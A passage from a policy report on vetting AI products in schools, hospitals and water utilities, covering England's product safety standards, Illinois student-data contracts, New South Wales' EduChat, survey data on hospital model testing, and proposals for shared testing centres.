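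A certificate will be much more useful if someone tests the product's behaviour instead of reading the supplier's policies. The EDDS Institute told Parliament that existing certification schemes rely heavily on suppliers' documents. Testing finished products is feasible. In October the British Standards Institution began selling tests of complete chatbots, including their instructions, document retrieval and guardrails, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*. Those tests can measure accuracy and toxic language, but a school product would also need tests of the hints it gives pupils and its distress alerts.

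### A homework tutor under the standards

Third Space Learning's *DfE Generative AI Product Safety Standards* assesses the company's spoken maths tutor, Skye, under all 13 headings of the standards and gives examples of strong and weak answers from suppliers. A head teacher could put the same questions to other companies, though Third Space Learning is assessing a product it sells. Applying the standards can take judgement. For example, they discourage names that suggest a person, and "Skye" might well do so in a product that talks. The Department for Education is working with the University of Oxford on examples of what the standards mean in practice, and the university's *Call for Submissions* invites contributions.

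Suppose a school is considering the homework tutor, which the supplier built on a rented general-purpose model. Staff can check a fair amount with a test account and an afternoon:

| Area | What the school can check | What it has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Type harmful requests, including misspelled ones and ones in other languages | How often the filter fails across thousands of conversations |
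| Monitoring | Write a made-up disclosure and time the alert | How many real disclosures the product misses |
| Testing | Ask for the supplier's test report and the model version it covers | Whether the report is complete and the test users resembled the school's pupils |
| Privacy | Read the contract and the list of companies that receive data | Whether those companies use and delete the data as promised |
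| Cognitive effects | Keep demanding the answer and see when the tutor gives in | Whether months of hints help pupils learn |
| Emotional effects | Try to get round the time limit, and look for flattery | Whether some pupils slowly become dependent |

Passing these checks is only modest evidence of safety. If staff try 60 harmful requests and the tutor blocks them all, its failure rate could still be as high as about 5% by the rule of three, and pupils will think of requests that teachers don't. The made-up disclosure tests whether the alert reaches the right person, but one obvious message is little evidence that the hints a frightened child might drop would trigger an alert.

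The school could save its test messages and repeat them every term. It should also repeat them when the model changes. The standards on testing don't require the supplier to announce a change, so the school needs to put that requirement in the contract.

Companies can also add AI to software a school already uses, and a school that vets only new purchases would miss it. In April 2026 an MP asked whether companies had to disclose AI features in platforms such as Google Workspace, and get consent, before primary pupils could use them. The minister replied that schools should carefully assess any use of AI by pupils, and referred to the product standards (Bailey, 2026, *Primary Education*).

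### American contracts on pupils' data

American vetting has focused on pupils' data, and states and districts do most of it. Illinois has one of the stricter laws, the Student Online Personal Protection Act. Since July 2021, a company has needed a written agreement with an Illinois school or district before receiving pupils' data. The district must publish the agreement, along with a list of subcontractors that may see the data or a link to that list. So if the supplier of an AI homework tutor sends pupils' messages to a model developer, a parent should be able to find the developer's name. After a breach, the company has 30 days to tell the school, which then has 30 days to tell parents.

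Negotiating separate agreements would be a lot of work for small districts, so the Student Data Privacy Consortium, whose members include school districts, state agencies and suppliers, publishes a standard contract. A supplier that signs it with one district can offer the same terms to others in the state.

Unlike England's standards, the Illinois law is binding. But an AI tutor that gives pupils every answer, or tells a lonely pupil it is her best friend, could still comply fully with the law. Contracts also work only if someone checks that they are followed, as the allegations about the "Ed" chatbot in Los Angeles suggest.

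### Assistants that governments build or commission

The Australian state of New South Wales built its own assistant, NSWEduChat. Its Department of Education began a trial in 16 schools in early 2024 and expanded it to 50 the next term. All staff got access in October 2024, and all public-school pupils from Year 5 upwards got it in October 2025. The assistant runs on several language models and asks guiding questions instead of giving direct answers, according to Everingham in *NSW rolls out EduChat AI tool to all public school students*.

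The results reported so far mostly concern teachers' time. Government News reported that some in the trial said the assistant saved them more than an hour a week. The department later said that half of teachers had used it, across 2,197 schools, and that teachers and principals reported saving 90 minutes a week (*AI Is in Every NSW Public School Classroom*). These figures have no comparison group, and people tend to misjudge how much time a tool saves them. None of the figures measures whether pupils learned more or how often the filters failed. The department expanded access after positive feedback and high engagement, but the plain chatbot in Turkey might have had both too.

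Building an assistant centrally lets one expert team test it for every school, whereas Illinois leaves each district to manage its own contracts. It also means that a bad update reaches every school and that the department judges its own product.

England invited education companies and AI labs to bid to build AI tutors, and had chosen six companies by June 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Six companies selected as AI tutoring development partners* (2026). The tutors are for pupils in Years 9 and 10, who are mostly 13 to 15. The Department for Education's *Edtech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools* set out plans for tests under teacher supervision from the summer and national availability from 2027, for up to 450,000 disadvantaged pupils a year.

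The government supported the plan with research showing that one-to-one tuition from human tutors speeds up learning by about five months. Becky Francis, who runs the charity behind the research, said that evidence on AI tutoring was "in its infancy" (Chantler-Hicks, *DfE's AI tutoring plan prompt calls for more research*, 2026). Supervised tests also won't show how an AI tutor behaves when a pupil uses it alone at home. If the certification scheme goes ahead, the department will be using standards it wrote to certify products it commissioned.

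### Whether strict vetting drives people to consumer chatbots

Strict vetting could make pupils less safe. Vetting takes time and money, so schools would have fewer approved products and get them later. An approved AI tutor would refuse to give answers, stop after a set time and report worrying messages to the school. A pupil who wants the answer, or wants to talk about home without a teacher finding out, can open ChatGPT instead, and the school would get no alert.

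How much this matters depends on how many people switch. In an invented example, pupils have 10,000 conversations a month. A lightly vetted tutor mishandles 20 of every 10,000, a strictly vetted one mishandles 10, and a consumer chatbot mishandles 100. If a share *s* of the conversations moves to the consumer chatbot, strict vetting does more harm than light vetting when

10 × (1 − *s*) + 100 × *s* > 20

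which is true once *s* is above about 11%. If fewer than one conversation in nine moves, strict vetting is still safer.

No survey here measures that share, though some offer indirect evidence. *DfE invites bids from AI tutoring pilot partners* (Kenney) reports that 76% of teachers in a National Education Union survey said they used AI tools for daily work, up from 53% a year earlier. Demand is clearly high, and teachers who can't get an approved tool may well use an unapproved one. But England had no certification scheme during this growth, so strict vetting can't have caused it.

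The Information Commissioner's Office's *New research reveals growing gap between parental confidence and children's digital reality* describes a survey in which 41% of children said they had tried to get round parental controls, and nearly half of those had found it easy. The survey was about controls at home. English pupils have less opportunity to get round controls during the school day, because schools now have to be free of mobile phones by default.

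The New South Wales government offered its assistant partly as a safer alternative to ChatGPT and Gemini, according to iTnews' *NSW Education AI tool set to launch for students from October*. Half of its teachers have tried it, so people will use an approved product if it is free and easy to access. It is less clear whether they gave up consumer chatbots or now use both.

Light checks and quick approval make more sense for teachers' tools than for pupils', because a teacher can correct a poor lesson plan before anyone else sees it. England's standards are already less strict for teachers' products. A child may not recognise a bad answer or an unhealthy attachment. Schools also choose the tutor and may require pupils to use it for homework, so they have a responsibility for it that they don't have for a chatbot a pupil finds alone. A school could estimate how much pupils switch from consumer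 chatbots to an approved tutor by counting visits to those chatbots in its network logs before and after it introduces the tutor, but the logs would miss what pupils do on their phones at home.

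## Surveys of whether hospitals, utilities and schools can do the checks

A head teacher can check part of an AI homework tutor in an afternoon, but many other checks need someone who can draw a sample of patient records, replay a year of sensor readings or read a supplier's safety case critically. Surveys give a rough idea of how many organisations have such people. The most detailed surveys cover American hospitals and include direct questions about local testing. Surveys of utilities and schools mostly cover policies, staffing and training.

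### Local testing in US hospitals

The American Hospital Association surveys US hospitals about their information technology every year, and chief information officers typically answer. In a 2025 Health Affairs paper, Paige Nong and colleagues analysed the 2023 responses from 2,425 hospitals. According to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health, about 65% of hospitals used predictive models, such as sepsis scores, and 61% of those had checked their models' accuracy on their own data. Only 44% had checked whether the models worked worse for some groups of patients (bias), according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*. Hospitals that built their own models, had higher profit margins or belonged to a larger health system tested more often, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing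 their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*.

A government analysis adds the 2024 survey. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, give response rates of 58% in 2023 and 51% in 2024. These are the shares of hospitals with predictive AI that had checked all or most of their models:

| Check | 2023 | 2024 |
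|---|---|---|
| Bias, all hospitals | 44% | 57% |
| Accuracy, all hospitals | 63% | 71% |
| Accuracy, members of a health system | 66% | 76% |
| Accuracy, independent hospitals | 44% | 41% |

Testing became more common overall, but independent hospitals made no progress, and the gap in accuracy checks grew from 22 percentage points to 35.

Independent hospitals are also less likely to use predictive AI (37% do, compared with 86% of system members). As a result, roughly a fifth of hospitals in each group use predictive AI without reporting that they have checked most of it. There are more system members, so they make up about two-thirds of these hospitals, and a programme that helped only independent hospitals would miss them.

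### What hospitals mean by "evaluated"

The survey asks hospitals what share of their models have been evaluated "using data from your hospital or health system". A hospital in a group of twenty could therefore answer "all" even if only the group's largest hospital had tested the models. The largest hospital's patients may be quite different from those at a small rural one.

The question doesn't cover how many patients were in the test, when it took place or whether the hospital changed anything afterwards. A hospital that looked at 50 records several years ago could give the same answer as one that repeats a large study every year.

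In 2024, 15% of respondents didn't know whether their hospital had checked its models for accuracy, and 21% didn't know whether it had checked them for bias. About three-quarters of hospitals held more than one group accountable for evaluation, most often a special committee or department heads. Chang and colleagues compare this to banks, where risk managers and auditors check the work of frontline staff. Shared accountability could also mean that each group leaves the job to another.

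Nearly half the hospitals didn't answer the 2024 survey. The analysts gave more weight to responses from the kinds of hospital that were less likely to reply, such as small ones, but this can't correct for hospitals that didn't reply because they had no testing to report. If non-respondents with predictive AI tested as rarely as independent hospitals do, the true figure for accuracy checks would be about 56% instead of 71%.

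*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports that, in a 2024 survey, 47% of hospitals with predictive models had checked most or all of them for accuracy and bias and had monitored them after launch. Another 33% had done none of the three for most of their models.

### Generative AI has spread faster than testing data

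The AHA's next survey ran from April to October 2025 and had a response rate of 55%. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI. The share using generative AI built into the patient record system, the only kind counted in the previous year's figure, almost doubled from 32% to 61%. The most common product was the AI scribe, which 73% of hospitals used, and 32% had a chatbot for patients.

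The 2025 study reports which AI tools hospitals use and who made them, but gives no figures on testing. The latest national figures on local checks therefore seem to be from 2024, and they cover only predictive models. A hospital that can test a sepsis prediction model may not have the staff to check notes written by an AI scribe.

In 2024, 40% of hospitals that did all three checks on most of their predictive models already used generative AI, compared with 61% of those that did only one and 28% of those that did none. Everson and colleagues suggest that the most thorough testers wait for better evidence before adopting generative AI. The survey can't confirm this, because the hospitals also differ in money, size and software supplier.

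Small hospitals may now be catching up in their use of AI but not in testing it. After accounting for other differences, Richwine and colleagues found that critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly remote, were less likely than others to use predictive AI but about as likely to use generative AI. About half of all hospitals with AI said they had developed some of it themselves. Richwine and colleagues think this mostly means adapting commercial models, for example by writing instructions for them. A hospital that does this is also an integrator, so it has no outside supplier to test the part it developed.

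### Water utilities

The American Water Works Association (AWWA) surveyed 2,171 people in the water industry in September and October 2025. In *Infrastructure replacement, financing remain top challenges for water industry* (2026), 56% expected generative AI to have some positive effect, but 49% said they had no policy governing its use. Utilities with a policy don't necessarily test AI, since the policy may only bar staff from pasting customers' details into a chatbot.

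The survey was voluntary and anonymous, so it has no response rate comparable to the hospitals', and several respondents may work for the same utility. About two-thirds of respondents came from systems with more than 10,000 connections, according to Water Finance & Management's *Familiar issues top AWWA’s State of the Water Industry report*. Most American systems are far smaller. In *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems*, Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky (2026) count about 45,000 systems that serve 3,300 people or fewer and about 5,000 medium and large ones.

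Philip Stupak, a former White House cyber official, said at a conference in October 2026 that small utilities typically have one to three technical employees, who cover several jobs and rely heavily on contractors, MeriTalk reported. This is one expert's description, but surveys also find staffing shortages. WaterWorld's *Aging infrastructure remains top concern in Black & Veatch's 2026 water utility survey* reports that 71% of more than 600 respondents called them a significant barrier. Black & Veatch is an engineering firm that works for utilities and may gain from such findings.

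In the same survey, 70% said they collected enough operational data, but only 19% said they used it effectively. Many utilities may therefore already have the sensor readings they need to test an AI adviser. One person could check the 720 recommendations from a 30-day silent trial of the chlorine adviser in three working days, at two minutes each. Small utilities are more likely to lack someone who can design the trial and judge which differences are dangerous.

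Estimates of how many utilities use AI vary widely. An older American survey, *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Drinking Water Operations*, found that 12 of the utilities surveyed (24%) had used some form of AI, mostly in experiments or partial systems. The sample was so small that, even if it was random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 37%. Lack of expertise was among the most common barriers. WaterWorld's *The State of Asset Management in Water & Wastewater* (2026), which surveyed 100 professionals about looking after pipes and equipment, called AI adoption "almost nonexistent". But according to the law firm Burges Salmon, water companies in England and Wales told their regulator, Ofwat, that they already used AI in maintenance, network management and customer service. Those companies are mostly large regional ones that can afford specialists.

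### Schools

US surveys of schools have asked mainly about training and policies. RAND, a research organisation, found that 48% of school districts had trained teachers to use AI by autumn 2024, up from 23% a year earlier. The share was 67% in low-poverty districts and 39% in high-poverty ones. This training may have been a single one-hour session, and teachers who have learned to plan lessons with a chatbot haven't necessarily learned to test its filters.

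In a 2025 RAND survey, 45% of principals said their school or district had a policy or guidance on AI. In a Gallup survey of about 2,200 teachers that spring, only 19% said their school had an AI policy. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the questions and samples differed, but some schools probably have a policy that their teachers have never seen.

None of these figures shows how many schools tried to get an AI tutor to give away answers, or sent it a made-up disclosure to see whether an alert arrived. A survey could ask schools for the date of their last such test and what they did about the result. Those answers would be harder to exaggerate than a yes-or-no answer about having a policy.

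### Sharing the work

Most small organisations won't be able to hire their own testers, so several proposals would have them share the work. In an invented example, testing an AI assistant for hospital wards takes 40 days of general work, such as trying to break its safeguards, and 5 days of work on each hospital's own patients and records. In total, 100 hospitals would need 4,500 days if each did everything, but 540 if one team did the general tests for all of them.

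A regulator could do the shared part of the checks, as the FDA does for some medical devices. This suits small hospitals, which would get the result without paying for it, but the regulator has to keep up with frequent updates and may also be short of staff. A regional service could test products for a group of utilities or school districts, and would know more about local conditions. Software suppliers can also build tests into their products. Among hospitals with the leading record system, 80% had checked the accuracy of most of their models, compared with 52% of other hospitals, though the difference may be because hospitals with that system have more money. But the supplier chooses the measure used in a built-in test, and Epic's first measure of sepsis was misleading.

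Water utilities already have something similar for security. The Water Watch Center, set up in August 2026 by the National Rural Water Association and a group of volunteer hackers, pays security companies to monitor rural utilities' networks and advise them. By November it was helping utilities in 26 states for free (Geller, 2026, *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help*). In Texas, a separate state and federal project offers free assessments, repairs and defensive tools. MeriTalk also describes regional security centres at Texas universities, where students gain experience by helping organisations that have no experts.

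A similar centre for AI could keep a set of test cases for each widely used product, rerun them whenever the model changed and warn every customer about new faults. It would need different staff, because someone who watches for intruders won't necessarily notice a bad chlorine dose. Money is also a reason to share. A bill before Congress would provide $600 million a year for water cybersecurity. Split evenly, that would give each of about 50,000 systems $12,000, which isn't enough to pay for a specialist.

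### The dispute over testing laboratories

The best-known plan for sharing tests in health care is a national network of "assurance laboratories," which leaders of the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) and two federal health officials proposed in the medical journal JAMA at the end of 2023. The laboratories would test AI products on data from many patients and report how well they worked, which would help hospitals without their own researchers. CHAI, whose members include the Mayo Clinic, Duke, Stanford and Microsoft, later co-wrote the accreditation guidance for hospitals.

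Critics pointed to conflicts of interest. Large university hospitals were the obvious hosts for the laboratories, but many of them develop AI themselves or have partnerships with technology companies. Their laboratories might have to test a competitor's product, or one from a company that funds them. Start-ups also feared having to pay established organisations for approval. In 2024, Republican members of Congress raised these conflicts of interest with the FDA. That October, CHAI published draft rules that would require laboratories to disclose their ties to developers.

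The Trump administration has opposed the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) more openly. In autumn 2025 the deputy health secretary, Jim O'Neill, said the coalition did not speak for the government. Hospitals can still pay a private laboratory for a test, but without federal support they have less reason to expect regulators to accept the result.

The concern about conflicts of interest is justified, and disclosure alone wouldn't remove it. A stronger rule would bar a laboratory from testing products made by its owners, partners or competitors. Hospitals could also pay for the tests jointly, so that laboratories don't depend on the companies whose products they test. But objecting to who runs the laboratories doesn't help a small hospital that has nobody to test its AI scribe.

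A 2023 commentary in Nature Medicine, which Everson and colleagues cite, argues that hospitals should test models repeatedly on their own patients instead of relying on tests done elsewhere. This objection would apply even to a perfectly independent laboratory. The sepsis model's accuracy differed considerably between four health systems, which supports the argument. However, a hospital with no testers can't follow this advice without help, and a laboratory could at least reject products that work badly everywhere.

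### Which checks have to be local

The general tests are easiest to share because the answer is much the same for every customer. Checks that depend on a site's staff, equipment or patients have to take place there, though an outside team can design them and help with the analysis:

| A shared team can | Each site still has to |
|---|---|
| Try to break the product's safeguards | Check what the product can reach on its own network |
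| Rerun standard cases after a model update | Replay some of its own recent cases |
| Write a method for setting an alert threshold | Set the threshold on its own patients |
| Supply wrong doses for an operator exercise | Run the exercise with its own operators |
| Write made-up disclosures for testing a tutor | See whether its own safeguarding lead gets the alert and responds |

Sites can also pool results from local checks, but an average may hide a problem at one of them. Suppose 12 hospitals use the same AI scribe and each audits 50 notes a month. If 1 final note in 200 contains a serious error, the hospitals should find about 3 errors a month between them. If the rate at one hospital were ten times higher because the scribe makes more mistakes with the local accent, the expected total would rise only to about 5, which could easily be chance. But 2 or 3 of those errors would come from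 that hospital's 50 notes, where the usual rate would produce one every four months. A shared centre that kept each hospital's results separate would have good reason to investigate that one.
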